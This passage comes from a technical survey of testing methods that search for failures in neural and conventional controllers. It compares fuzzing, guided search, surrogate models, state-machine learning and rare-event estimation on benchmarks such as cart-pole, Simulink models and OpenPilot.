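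They kept only controllers that failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. Each method then searched for a first failure 20 times on each controller. The competing methods included G-Model, which trains a generative model on random tests and uses it to produce new ones. The table gives the average number of tests to the first failure, along with $1/p$, the expected number for random testing, estimated from the failure counts.

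| | Cart-pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| Random testing, expected ($1/p$) | 442 | 610 | 1,786 | 893 |
| Random testing, measured | 491.5 | 532.8 | 2,177.1 | 1,261.3 |
| Prior Random Testing | 62.65 | 70.15 | 444.3 | 524.9 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341.4 | 616.1 | 96.0 | 1,268.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2,182.6 | 613.5 | 1,502.4 | 1,116.6 |
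| Quality-diversity search | 1,616.5 | 566.9 | 656.1 | 1,789.3 |
| G-Model | 657.5 | 836.3 | over 96,192 | 4,008.2 |

Prior Random Testing needed significantly fewer tests than random testing on all four controllers, and fewer than every other method on cart-pole and Lunar Lander. MDPFuzz needed fewer on Mountain Car. On the humanoid, Prior Random Testing's lead over CureFuzz ($p$-value 0.21) and over quality-diversity search (0.17) could be due to chance. G-Model found a Mountain Car failure in only one of its 20 searches.

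An average over 20 random searches has a standard error of about 22 percent. If the baseline is instead the $1/p$ from 100,000 tests, the speed-up changes from 7.8 to 7.1 on cart-pole, from 7.6 to 8.7 on Lunar Lander, from 4.9 to 4.0 on Mountain Car and from 2.4 to 1.7 on the humanoid. Lin and colleagues claim that their method at least halves the number of tests that random testing needs on every task, but the larger sample suggests a reduction of about 41 percent on the humanoid.

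MDPFuzz's figure of 96.0 tests on Mountain Car excludes the 2,000 passing random tests it received beforehand. At this controller's failure rate, 2,000 random tests have a 67 percent chance of including a failure. A tester who stopped at the first failure, whether it came during preparation or afterwards, would need about 1,230 tests on average, nearly three times as many as with Prior Random Testing. The 96.0 figure is fair only for a tester who already has the 2,000 runs.

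Prior Random Testing was also the fastest on every task. On Mountain Car it took 2.2 seconds, compared with 4.7 for MDPFuzz, even with preparation time excluded, because it needs very little computation to choose tests. That advantage would disappear with a simulator that takes half a minute per run, because the total time would then depend on the number of tests.

### How much of the gain comes from the guess

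At best, spreading tests out halves the number that random testing needs, which on cart-pole would mean 221 tests. Prior Random Testing needed 63, so the guess about where failures lie must account for at least a further factor of 3.5. The same calculation gives 4.3 for Lunar Lander and 2.0 for Mountain Car. On the humanoid, spreading tests out could alone explain the whole gain.

These factors are only indirect evidence, because the limit of one half is an average over all the places where failures could lie. On a single controller, a search that starts at the edges may do well by luck. Lin and colleagues did not run their program without the guess or with a wrong one. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would not remove the guess entirely, since the program would still measure gaps in a way that favours the edges. A better control would swap the guesses, using the middle for cart-pole and the edges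 for Mountain Car, and repeat the searches on several controllers per task.

In Mountain Car, the guess was partly wrong. It was position −0.5 with zero speed, but the failures lay near −0.3, a fifth of the range away. The search still needed only a quarter of the tests that random testing would need.

Whether failures lie at the edges also depends on how the scenario ranges were chosen. Lin and colleagues changed the standard starting ranges for three of the tasks. A range centred on the easiest start, as in cart-pole, has its hardest starts at the edges, and widening the range makes those edges harder still. Guessing that failures lie at the edges is less likely to work when someone else has set the ranges, or when the middle values aren't the easy ones.

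### When the reward points the wrong way

Lin and colleagues plotted the reward of thousands of random tests against the tests' starting values to explain why the rival methods' performance varied so much from task to task.

- On cart-pole, the map was flat outside the failures and gave the search nothing to follow.
- On Lunar Lander, passing runs that started near the centre earned low rewards, while the failures lay towards one corner. A search that follows low rewards would therefore go to the wrong place.
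- On Mountain Car, a zone of low reward surrounded the failures and led the search to them.

On the humanoid map, some failures were next to runs of middling reward and others were among runs of high reward. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz found a failure quickly in some searches and slowly in others. Their slowest searches took 5,135 and 7,858 tests, compared with 3,069 for random testing and 1,461 for Prior Random Testing. This map is less reliable than the others because Lin and colleagues had to pick two of the 47 dimensions to plot, and they chose the pair, out of 1,081 possible pairs, in which the failures clustered most.

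CureFuzz also uses the reward, yet it needed about 16 times as many tests as MDPFuzz on Mountain Car. How a search weighs the reward against other signals, such as novelty, can matter as much as how well the reward indicates where failures lie.

A tester can draw such a map from a few hundred random runs before choosing between a reward-guided search and a guess about where failures lie. It is easy to see when the reward is flat, but harder to tell whether a varied reward steers the search away from failures, since that depends on where the failures are.

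### Block-shaped and point-shaped failures

The same guess about where failures lie could work for many controllers if they all failed in the same places. To check this, Lin and colleagues trained three controllers with different learning algorithms for each of three tasks, cart-pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car. They ran up to 100,000 tests on each controller and plotted the failures.

In the tests, some failures formed solid blocks roughly where the guess had put them, and these blocks appeared under different learning algorithms for the same task. Other failures were isolated points, scattered over the range and unrelated to the guess. Prior Random Testing reaches the blocks early because of the guess, but it finds the isolated points only by spreading its tests evenly, which saves little testing.

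Lin and colleagues conclude that the location of the blocks depends more on the task than on the controller. If so, a tester could make the guess once and reuse it for every new version of the controller. Three controllers per task is a small sample, though, and all were trained on standard benchmarks. Lin and colleagues left the humanoid out of this check because even two values in each of its 47 dimensions would give about 140 trillion combinations.

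### Teaching the search what people find dangerous

An expert may find it easier to recognise a dangerous moment than to say which starting conditions lead to it. Du and Driggs-Campbell used this kind of judgement in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* to test a neural network that drives a car on a three-lane highway. At each step, an adaptive stress testing solver chose one of five manoeuvres for each of the eight nearest vehicles, which gives 390,625 combinations. They had no model of how likely each combination was, so they replaced the usual likelihood term with a danger score.

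People labelled recorded moments as dangerous or safe, and a second neural network learned to predict the labels. This network makes several predictions for the same moment, each with slightly different weights. If $\mu$ is their average and $\sigma^2$ their variance, the solver's reward at each step before the end of the run is

$$R = (1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h,$$

where $h$ is a simple score based on the distance to the vehicle ahead and $\beta$ puts the two on a similar scale. When the predictions disagree, the reward should rely more on $h$.

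This safeguard is weak because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so the learned judgement always keeps at least three quarters of the weight. If half the predictions are 0.1 and half are 0.9, they don't indicate whether the moment is dangerous, but the variance is only 0.16 and the learned judgement still gets 84 percent of the weight.

Du and Driggs-Campbell compared this reward with $h$ alone from the same starting conditions. They judged the failing runs by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for assigning blame in accidents that doesn't depend on the human labels. In one of two set-ups, the median share of unsafe steps rose from 21 to 32 percent, and the other showed a shift in the same direction. The labels therefore led to runs in which the car under test drove worse. They did not measure how many tests the solver needed to find a first failure,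 so the experiment doesn't show whether the labelling saved any simulation.

### Writing the guess as a score

A comparison that does switch a guess on and off comes from Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*. Their tool, ATheNA, works with Simulink, a program in which engineers build a control system from connected blocks and simulate it. It combines a robustness score derived from the requirement, $f_{\text{req}}$, with a score that an engineer writes by hand, $f_{\text{guess}}$:

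$$f = w\,f_{\text{req}} + (1-w)\,f_{\text{guess}}.$$

The search looks for low values of $f$. If a car must stay below 120 miles per hour, the engineer's score could be the average braking minus the average throttle, which steers the search towards hard acceleration without using the car's speed.

The experiments covered seven models with 27 requirements, some of them under two sets of input ranges, for a total of 39 cases. Each case had 50 searches per weight, with at most 300 tests per search. The table shows the share of searches that found a failure, both across all cases and for five individual cases.

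| Case | Requirement score only | Guess only | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 cases | 57 percent | 57 percent | 65 percent |
| Car stays below 120 mph, second set of ranges | 18 percent | 78 percent | 78 percent |
| Fourth gear stays engaged for 2.5 seconds | 4 percent | 62 percent | 50 percent |
| Car stays below 65 mph if the engine turns slowly, wide ranges | 90 percent | 54 percent | 90 percent |
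| The same requirement, narrow ranges | 6 percent | 32 percent | 18 percent |
| Gap between two cars keeps recovering | 0 | 0 | 6 percent |

Across all cases, the guess alone did as well as the requirement score alone, and the mix did better than either. The gap between cars was the only case where the mix found failures that neither score found alone, but it found them in just 3 of 50 searches. Choosing the best weight for each case would have raised the total to 69 percent, though a tester couldn't know that weight in advance.

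The two rows about the slow engine use the same guess, which aims for a throttle of 45 percent and little braking. The guess did much worse than the requirement score with the wide ranges and much better with the narrow ones. The narrow ranges cap the throttle at 44 percent, so aiming for 45 means using the highest throttle allowed. So whether the guess helps can depend on limits that have nothing to do with the controller.

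Only two of the seven models contain a learned controller, one for a levitating magnet and one for a steam condenser. In the six cases that use these two models, the requirement score alone found failures in 138 of 300 searches, and the equal mix found them in 142. Nearly all of the overall gain came from conventional systems, so this experiment offers little evidence that such guesses help with neural networks.

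To write the scores, one of the experimenters spent about five hours studying each model, and the group then spent about 15 minutes on each requirement. A run of the car transmission model takes 0.36 seconds, so 50,000 runs would fit in five hours, far more than the 300 allowed per search. By the break-even rule, writing the scores is worthwhile only for slower simulators or for an engineer who already knows the system.

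To see whether people could write a guess more quickly, two undergraduates were given a short description of six cases. They took about six minutes per score, and 8 of their 12 scores led to a failure in a single search of up to 1,500 tests. The other methods were not tested with the same single search, so we can't tell whether the students' guesses were any better than the requirement score or random testing.

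### Searching around tests that engineers have already written

A company that has tested its system by hand already has a record of what its engineers consider important. *Simulation-based Testing of Simulink Models with Test Sequence and Test Assessment Blocks* (Formica, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced HECATE, which searches for failures around such tests. An engineer replaces some of the fixed values in an existing test with parameters, each with a lower and an upper limit. HECATE then varies the parameters, guided by a score it derives from the test's pass conditions. *Test Case Generation for Simulink Models* (2025) applies the tool to electric bicycles, where the test supplies the desired speed in place of the rider.

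HECATE and S-TaLiRo were compared on 16 models, with 50 searches per model and at most 300 tests per search. HECATE found a failure in 98.1 percent of searches, and S-TaLiRo, which searched the full range of inputs, found one in 72.0 percent. Successful searches took 28 tests on average with HECATE and 100 with S-TaLiRo. On the two neural controllers that also appear in the ATheNA experiment, HECATE found a failure in every search, while S-TaLiRo found one in 56 percent of searches on the magnet and 18 percent on the steam condenser.

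These figures probably overstate the benefit. The experimenters wrote many of the tests themselves to target critical parts of the input range. Where a model met its requirement, they planted a fault in it. Someone who knows where the fault is can hardly avoid using that knowledge when writing a test. A fairer experiment would use tests written before anyone knew about the fault.

HECATE did slightly worse than S-TaLiRo on one model, a line of five cars, with 70 percent against 74. In *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Domain Knowledge*, Formica, Lawford and Menghi (2025) attribute unusually weak results on an automotive benchmark to the domain knowledge and the system, not to the tool. But testers cannot separate the tool from the knowledge they give it, because they don't know in advance whether that knowledge is good, so an evaluation should include bad guesses as well.

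They also suggest sources that neither tool uses yet, such as bug reports from similar controllers and records of which parts of a model change most often. Both would let a tester base the guess on past failures instead of intuition.

### Asking a language model for the guess

A language model could supply the same kind of guess. It can read the short text that the students in the ATheNA experiment worked from, and Prior Random Testing needs only one value per dimension. Preparation would take only seconds, so the tester could ask for ten different guesses.

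However, if only one of ten guesses is good, testing all ten in turn takes ten times as long as testing the good one alone, so searching with the good guess must be more than ten times faster than random testing to save time. Standard benchmarks would also be a poor way to evaluate the idea, because a model's training data may describe where cart-pole controllers fail. A correct guess would then be weak evidence that the model can guess well for a new machine.

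### Does a guess find only the failures people expect?

One objection to using a guess is that it leads the search to failures somebody has already imagined, which the developer may have already trained the controller to avoid. Lin and colleagues cite work by Eniser and others in which a controller passed a difficult version of a task but failed an easier one. The isolated failures in Lin and colleagues' own plots also support the objection, because the guess did not help find them.

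How serious this is depends on what the search does with the guess. Prior Random Testing mainly uses it to decide which tests to run first, then moves on to the rest of the range as the gaps near the guessed values fill up. After 10,000 cart-pole tests, its starting states covered about 1.3 times the effective volume of random ones, by the entropy measure Lin and colleagues used for MDPFuzz. Quality-diversity search, by contrast, kept changing the failures it had already found and missed a group in which the cart starts at the left edge with almost no speed.

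HECATE is stricter, because it never searches outside the limits that the engineer sets, but it can still find unexpected faults within them. In a model of a hybrid car, Formica and colleagues added at most 4 kilometres per hour to the speeds in a standard city driving test. After 13 tests, the search found that requesting 3.8 kilometres per hour at the very start, when the original test keeps the car still, delayed the controller's switch to its normal mode, so the car took too long to reach the requested speed. The engineer's test had led the search to the right area, but nobody had predicted this fault.

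Uesato and colleagues faced a similar choice with their learned predictor of failures. They point out that a tester who knew every scenario's true failure probability should repeatedly run the one most likely to fail. With an imperfect predictor, this could mean repeating one that never fails. Their program therefore draws a batch of random scenarios, runs the one with the highest predicted risk, and then draws a new batch.

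The larger the batch, the more the search relies on the predictor. A batch of one is random testing. With batches of ten, only about one test in 1,000 runs a scenario from the half that the predictor rates as safer, because all ten draws have to come from that half. If the unexpected failures lie there, the search will almost never reach them, so the tester still needs to reserve some tests for random draws.

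## Testing when the controller and its training are unknown

Regulators or insurers who test a finished product often can only feed the controller observations and record its commands, without access to its weights, training log or earlier versions. They may have time for only a few runs, and they may be unable to repeat any of them exactly.

INDAGO, STARLA and DRLFuzz cannot be used in this setting because each needs information from the controller or its training. The other methods described so far still work, but some require a lot from the simulator.

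| Method | What the simulator must allow | What happens if runs don't repeat exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing, Prior Random Testing | Setting the scenario | Still works |
| MDPFuzz, CureFuzz | Setting the scenario and recording every state | The search can mistake noise for danger |
| Quality-diversity search | Setting the scenario and recording the behaviour | A stored failure may not happen again |
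| Adaptive stress testing, seed version | Reusing a random seed and reading the probability of each step | The search cannot return to a promising point |
| Go-Explore with replay | Choosing every disturbance and replaying a list of them | The search cannot return to a promising point |
| Rapidly exploring random tree | Saving and restoring the full state, or replaying the path to it | Works only with saved states |

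Noise distorts MDPFuzz's sensitivity estimate, which divides the change in reward by the size of the perturbation. If two runs of the same scenario differ by 20 points, a perturbation of size 0.05 produces a sensitivity of 400 from noise alone. Noise also makes a single pass weaker evidence that a scenario is safe. A scenario that fails one time in ten will pass five runs in a row 59 percent of the time.

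Whether test runs are repeatable depends on the controller as well as the simulator. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) connected OpenPilot, Comma AI's highway driver-assistance system, to the CARLA simulator. OpenPilot's components exchange messages without waiting for each other, so the order of events can vary between runs. To make runs repeatable, Norden and colleagues forced the control components to run one after another and use the simulator's clock. They could do this because OpenPilot's source code is public, although its neural networks came only as binary files. A tester with a fully sealed unit would have to ask the vendor for a repeatable version.

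### Simulating only the part of a run that changes

A tester who can restart a run from the middle doesn't need to simulate every scenario in full. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a winding track, using a laser scan of the track ahead. Each scenario is a different placement of three round obstacles. The scanner reaches 2 units on a track that spans nearly 16, so moving an obstacle near the end doesn't change what the car observes early on.

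Their program stores the states and scans of every run. After it moves an obstacle, it goes through the stored states in order and generates the scan the car would now receive at each one. It restarts the simulation from the first state where the scan has changed, so the controller does not need to run before that point.

The program grows a tree in which every node is a complete run. It picks a stored run, moves some obstacles and adds the resulting run to the tree. Elimelech and colleagues compared five versions of this search, each with more domain knowledge than the last, with three other methods, including Bayesian optimization, which uses a Gaussian process to choose tests. They ran each method 20 times on one controller and averaged the number of scenarios and controller calls up to the first failure.

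| Search | Domain knowledge | Scenarios | Controller calls | Calls per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | None | 182.05 | 11,564 | 64 |
| Genetic algorithm | Local perturbation, a way to combine scenarios, distance to collision | 193.80 | 10,030 | 52 |
| Bayesian optimization | Distance to collision, assumptions about how it varies | 123.14 | 7,901 | 64 |
| Random tree | None | 135.00 | 7,192 | 53 |
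| Random tree, perturbed obstacles | Local perturbation | 133.60 | 6,537 | 49 |
| Greedy tree | The same, plus distance to collision | 115.70 | 5,503 | 48 |
| Exploring tree | The same, plus similarity of scenarios | 96.05 | 4,703 | 49 |
| Exploring tree, full version | The same, plus similarity of runs | 88.75 | 4,524 | 51 |

The version with the most domain knowledge needed about half as many scenarios as random testing and 61 percent fewer controller calls. But with only 20 searches per method, the differences between successive versions of the tree could easily be luck. The advantage of the random tree without domain knowledge is probably luck, because its scenarios should be no more likely to fail than fresh random ones. Each scenario taken alone is a uniform random draw, and it often shares obstacles with one that has already passed.

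Local perturbation made almost no difference to the number of scenarios, perhaps because the changes were large. The program moved obstacles by random amounts with a standard deviation of 2 units in each direction, on a track only 1.6 units wide.

The reduction in calls per scenario doesn't depend on guessing where failures lie. But partial simulation may not explain all of it, because the genetic algorithm also needed only 52 calls per scenario, and Elimelech and colleagues don't describe it as reusing earlier runs.

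All this knowledge concerned the track and the car, so an outside tester could have supplied it. By the break-even rule, it was worth at most 93 runs on this controller, the difference between 182 and 89. Restarting a run partway through is harder with a sealed product. This network's output depends only on its current inputs, but the output of many controllers also depends on earlier ones. To restart such a controller, the tester would have to feed it the recorded observations to rebuild its memory. That avoids repeating the physics simulation but not the controller calls.

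### Building a copy of the closed loop

If only a few real runs are practical, a tester can use them to build a surrogate of the whole closed loop, meaning the controller and the machine together. This surrogate predicts the entire run, rather than one score per scenario as a Gaussian process usually does. The tester searches the surrogate for failures without using more real runs, then tries any it finds on the real system.

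*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* describes two earlier tools of this kind. ARISTEO fits models with standard methods from control engineering, then runs an ordinary black-box search on them. NN-Fal trains a neural network to map a run's inputs to its outputs, then applies methods that need the network's weights, such as gradient attacks. The tester can use these methods even when the controller's own weights are hidden, because they run on the trained network, whose weights the tester can read.

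The paper's own method, FalConN, learns a differential equation. The test system is a magnet that floats above a coil while a neural controller adjusts the current to hold it at a requested height. The tester controls only the requested height, between 1 and 3. After any large deviation, the magnet must return close to that height within two seconds and stay there for one. The search goes as follows:

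1. The program runs the real system once, switching the request at random between 1 and 3 every five seconds. If the magnet violates the requirement, the search is over.
2. It trains a small neural network to predict the magnet's acceleration from its position, its speed and the requested height. Adding up the predicted accelerations over time gives a simulated run, and training reduces the gap between simulated and recorded runs.
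3. It searches for a short formula that imitates the network, since an optimizer can handle a formula more easily.
4. It computes the sequence of requests that makes the formula violate the requirement most strongly.
5. It runs the real system with that sequence. If the magnet violates the requirement, the program returns the sequence as a failure.
6. If not, the surrogate or the optimizer was wrong. The program adds the new run to its data, trains the network again from scratch and returns to step 3.

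In one example, the formula predicted a robustness of −2.13, and the real system produced −2.014. Step 5 is necessary because a failure of the surrogate may not be a failure of the real system. One cause is that the optimizer needs a smooth score, so the program replaces the minimum of the margins $a_1,\dots,a_m$ with

$$-\frac{1}{k}\log\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{-k a_i}.$$

With $k=2$, the approximate minimum of the margins 0.79, 0.25, 0.54 and 0.50 is −0.21, although the true minimum is 0.25 and the run is safe. A larger $k$ makes the approximation more accurate but the optimization harder.

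The published comparison uses results from a 2024 competition in which tools could choose their inputs freely. The table shows how many of ten searches found a failure and how many real runs the searches took on average. FReaK, another surrogate method, fits a linear model to transformed measurements.

| Requirement | FalConN | FReaK | ARISTEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the requested height | 10 of 10, 3.0 runs | 10 of 10, 2.0 runs | 5 of 10, 133.4 runs |
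| The same, with a wider tolerance | 10 of 10, 2.4 runs | 10 of 10, 30.9 runs | None |
| A set pattern of movement in the first three seconds | 6 of 10, 4.8 runs | 10 of 10, 192.3 runs | None |

Random testing found a failure of the first requirement in all ten searches, after 38.6 runs on average. ARISTEO did worse than this, so building a surrogate does not guarantee fewer runs. For the third requirement, FalConN's average leaves out four searches that used up their budget of ten runs. If those are included, FalConN used about 11.5 runs per failure found, still far fewer than FReaK.

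These counts leave out the computing time for training and optimization. The other tools' figures come from the competition report, not from new runs on the same computer. The magnet is an easy system to copy because it has one input, smooth motion and no sudden changes of mode. A car that steers from camera images would be much harder to copy, because the surrogate would have to learn how the controller reacts to everything the camera might record.

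### Learning a state machine and checking it

When a system accepts only a limited set of inputs, a tester can model it as a state machine, which specifies the output and next state for each input in each state. In 1999, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed black-box checking, which uses such models to find bugs. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, measured how well it works.

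A learning program sends input sequences to the real system and builds a state machine that reproduces the outputs. A model checker then searches every path through this state machine for one that violates the requirement. If it finds one, the tester runs the same inputs on the real system. If the real system also violates the requirement, the tester has found a bug. Otherwise, the state machine was wrong, and the learning program uses the run to correct it. If the model checker finds no violation, the tester tries more input sequences on both the state machine and the real system until their outputs differ or the testing budget runs out.

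Many users of these tools check the requirement only after learning the complete machine. Pellen and colleagues checked it after every correction to the learned copy, on 77 models of real network software and industrial controllers. On average, they found each bug with 3.4 percent of the queries needed to learn the complete machine. For one system with 3,966 states, copies averaging 29 states were enough to find violations of 5 of its 17 requirements. They found 94 percent of the violations in a set of 30 industrial programs, some of which were too large to learn completely within the budget.

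The 3.4 percent figure measures the saving over learning everything, which a tester who only wants to find a bug would not do. On some of the simpler systems, Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with a tester that generates tests from the requirement alone. Black-box checking needed an average of 260 queries per bug, while the other tester needed 1,498. The real gap is probably larger, because the other tester found violations of only about 70 percent of the requirements, even with ten times as many tests as black-box checking had queries.

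None of the 77 systems was a neural network. For the cart-pole controller, a tester could use three pushes as inputs and a few ranges of lean as outputs. If every run starts identically, the same pushes will always give the same outputs. But the cart's position and speed vary continuously, so there may be no finite machine that matches the system exactly. The copy could then keep growing without ever being complete, though it could still expose a failure as it grows.

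### Reusing an adversary on another controller

A sequence of disturbances that makes one controller fail may not work on another, because the other controller responds differently to the first disturbance. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) trained an adversary that chooses each move based on the current situation. They derived its reward from temporal-logic requirements, so the adversary gets the highest reward when it obeys its own rules, such as a speed limit, and still makes the controller fail.

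In their simplest experiment, the adversary chases an evader on a grid. They trained it on a 4 by 4 grid against an evader that moves two cells at a time, and it made a capture from 68 percent of the 240 starting positions. Ten random adversaries averaged about 10 percent. They then changed the game without retraining it:

| Change | Trained adversary | Random adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Evader moves 4 cells at a time | 72.5 percent | 2.9 percent |
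| 5 by 5 grid | 70.3 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 10 by 10 grid | 9.3 percent | 0.3 percent |

The evader followed the same hand-written escape rule throughout. The experiment therefore shows that the adversary can cope with a different grid or a faster evader, but not that it can defeat a controller with a different strategy.

Qin and colleagues also prove that reusing an adversary is guaranteed to work under a certain condition. Suppose the adversary makes the original controller violate its requirement by a margin $\tau$, and every quantity in the requirement stays within $\varepsilon$ of its original value when the adversary faces the new controller. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\tau$, the new controller fails too. For example, if the adversary brings a car half a metre inside the minimum safe gap, and the new car's gap never differs from the old one's by more than 0.3 metres, the new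 car also comes too close. A tester with a black-box controller can't verify this condition in advance and must run the adversary to find out whether the controller fails.

Training an adversary can take few runs. Against a hand-written controller in a lane-change scenario, an adversary caused a collision in 71 percent of runs after 106 training runs, which took two and a half hours, and in 76 percent after 371 training runs, which took nine and a half hours. Corso (2021), in the thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, transfers a different kind of knowledge from earlier tasks. He reuses their estimates of how promising each situation is for causing a failure, and learns how much weight to give each task's estimates. This reduced the number of samples needed, though the driving controllers he tested also followed hand-written rules.

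A testing organisation could train adversaries on controllers it has full access to, then use its few runs on a sealed product to test the adversaries that worked best. If none of them makes the product fail, the product may be safe, or it may just have different weaknesses from those controllers.

### Estimating how often a sealed controller fails

An insurer needs to know both how the controller fails and how often. Given a model of how likely each scenario is, the insurer can estimate the failure rate by importance sampling, which samples dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and weights the results to correct for this. The method requires no access to the controller's internals.

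Suppose the strength of a side wind follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the controller fails whenever the strength is above 4. The failure probability is $3.2\times10^{-5}$, or about 1 in 31,600. If the tester draws from a normal distribution with mean 4 instead, half of his tests fail. A failure at strength $x$ gets the weight

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = e^{8-4x}.$$

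If his first four draws are 3.4, 3.9, 4.2 and 4.8, the first two pass and count as zero, and the other two fail, with weights of 0.000151 and 0.000014. The average over all four tests is $4.1\times10^{-5}$, already close to the true value. He needs about 450 tests for a typical error of 10 percent, compared with 3.2 million random ones.

The weights give a correct estimate only if the tester's distribution reaches every kind of failure. If the controller also fails at wind strengths below −4, the true probability of failure is twice as high, but a sampler centred on 4 will almost never draw such a wind. The tester will report half the true probability, and the results will show no sign of the error. Corso's thesis proposes a sampler that chooses each disturbance based on the current state. It is more efficient than plain importance sampling but harder to use when there are many states.

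Multilevel splitting doesn't require the tester to choose a dangerous distribution in advance. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Let $g$ be a guiding score that falls as danger rises, and let $L_1 > L_2 > \dots > L_K$ be thresholds that end at failure. Then

$$P(g<L_K)=P(g<L_1)\times P(g<L_2\mid g<L_1)\times\cdots\times P(g<L_K\mid g<L_{K-1}).$$

Suppose $g$ is the shortest time to collision during a run, and a run fails if $g$ is below 0.1 seconds. The tester runs 1,000 random scenarios and keeps the 100 with the lowest $g$. The highest $g$ among those 100 becomes the threshold. He replaces the other 900 scenarios with copies of the 100, then perturbs and reruns each copy. He keeps a change only if $g$ stays below the threshold. If the changed scenario is less likely than the original, he also rejects some changes at random, so that the scenarios keep their natural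 proportions. He then repeats the process with a lower threshold.

| Stage | Threshold | Share of scenarios below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 seconds | 10 percent |
| 2 | 1.5 seconds | 10 percent |
| 3 | 0.6 seconds | 10 percent |
| 4 | 0.1 seconds | 15 percent |

The estimated failure rate is $0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.15 = 0.00015$. Estimating it takes 3,700 runs if the tester perturbs each copy once per stage. At that failure rate, 3,700 random tests would have a 57 percent chance of finding no failures. However, perturbing each copy only once per stage leaves many copies nearly identical, and perturbing each one ten times would raise the total to 28,000 runs.

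The method needs a likelihood model, a score and a local perturbation, and all three can go wrong in the ways described earlier. It also needs repeatable runs, because without them a scenario that scores below the threshold on one run might score above it on the next. Random testing and importance sampling don't need repeatable runs, because the tester can treat the noise as part of the random draw.

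### The OpenPilot test

Norden and colleagues used both methods on OpenPilot, which by then had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads. In each scenario, OpenPilot drove on a simulated highway with five other vehicles for up to ten seconds. The researchers varied the weather, the starting positions and the behaviour of the other drivers, and based their model of those drivers on recorded traffic. They counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

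About 1 in 10,000 runs failed. At roughly 20 metres per second, that is one failure every 1,250 miles. At this failure rate, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to ten compared with the same number of random runs. Random testing did better for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. Importance sampling with a generative model trained on the failures reduced the variance by a factor of about 100, even counting the runs spent on splitting.

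They checked their estimates against 160,000 random runs. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, those runs contain only about 16 failures, so the reference value itself has a standard error of about 25 percent.

The rate of one event per 1,250 miles applies to the simulation, and the real rate could be very different. At that rate, OpenPilot would have had 8,000 such events in its 10 million miles, yet Norden and colleagues knew of no publicly discussed incidents. Human drivers supervise the real system and could have prevented many of them; Comma AI claimed that drivers took over about once an hour. The simulated version also lacked the radar that most cars running OpenPilot have, which might have prevented some of the crashes. If the model of traffic or weather is wrong, more runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct that error.

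The failures fell into four groups, which combined direct sunlight or rain with low or high relative speed. A tester without access to OpenPilot's internal data could have found these groups but not their cause. Norden and colleagues examined that data and found that in one crash the vision system's output had correctly indicated uncertainty about where the car ahead was. The planning system gave this uncertainty too little weight and accelerated into the car.

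The search needs only one number from each run, so a vendor could host the simulator and let an outsider run the search without revealing how the controller works or even what the scenario settings mean. The outsider would have to trust the vendor to compute that number honestly.

### What test runs alone cannot prove

A controller that passes every test could still crash in a scenario nobody tried. Test runs therefore can't prove a controller safe without an assumption about how it behaves in untested scenarios.

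One such assumption is a limit on how fast the guiding score can change. Suppose the tester rescales every scenario dimension to a length of 1 and knows that two scenarios' scores never differ by more than the scenarios' largest difference in any one dimension. A test with a score above 0.1 then proves that every scenario within 0.1 of it in each dimension is also safe. Five tests cover the range of one dimension, so 625 would be enough for cart-pole's four dimensions, but the 47 dimensions of Lin and colleagues' humanoid would take about $7\times10^{32}$. Test runs also can't confirm the assumption, because they can miss a narrow spike between two tested scenarios. The isolated failures that Lin and colleagues found could well be such spikes.

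For state machines, testers usually assume a limit on the number of hidden states. Pellen and colleagues say that such assumptions are usually unrealistic, but that without one, nobody can be sure that a learned machine is correct. Even with a limit, the number of test sequences grows quickly with their length. With 200 possible inputs, trying every pair from a known state takes 40,000 sequences, and trying every triple takes 8 million.

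Without such assumptions, the tester can only make statistical claims, and the number of random runs limits how strong those claims can be, according to the $3/p$ rule. Clean runs from a guided search don't strengthen the claims, because the search doesn't sample runs at their natural frequency.

Splitting can estimate a failure rate of one in a million from 10,000 runs, but the estimate depends on the search having reached every kind of failure. Suppose a separate failure region has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and scores don't fall as scenarios get closer to it. Ten thousand random tests would have a 63 percent chance of hitting it. A splitting search that starts from 1,000 random scenarios has about a 10 percent chance of hitting it at the start, and if it misses, it will probably never find it.

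After a software update, clean runs on the old version count for the new one only if the tester assumes that the update made nothing worse, which he cannot check in a sealed product. Norden and colleagues note that industrial driving systems change regularly and that testing has to keep up, for example daily. At thirty seconds a run, one computer can complete 2,880 runs a day, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 960 if none fails.

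## Using training records and earlier versions of the controller

A developer who has just trained a controller has the log of its training runs and often several versions saved along the way. Collecting these records takes no extra work, but they describe weaker controllers than the one under test. To use them, the tester must assume that the finished controller still has some of the same weaknesses.

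### Learning from weaker versions

The more reliable a controller is, the fewer failures there are to learn from. Uesato and colleagues' simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs, so collecting 100 falls would take about 11 million runs. It fell far more often under earlier versions of its controller, and the researchers used those falls to train a failure predictor, a network that estimates how likely a scenario is to end in failure.

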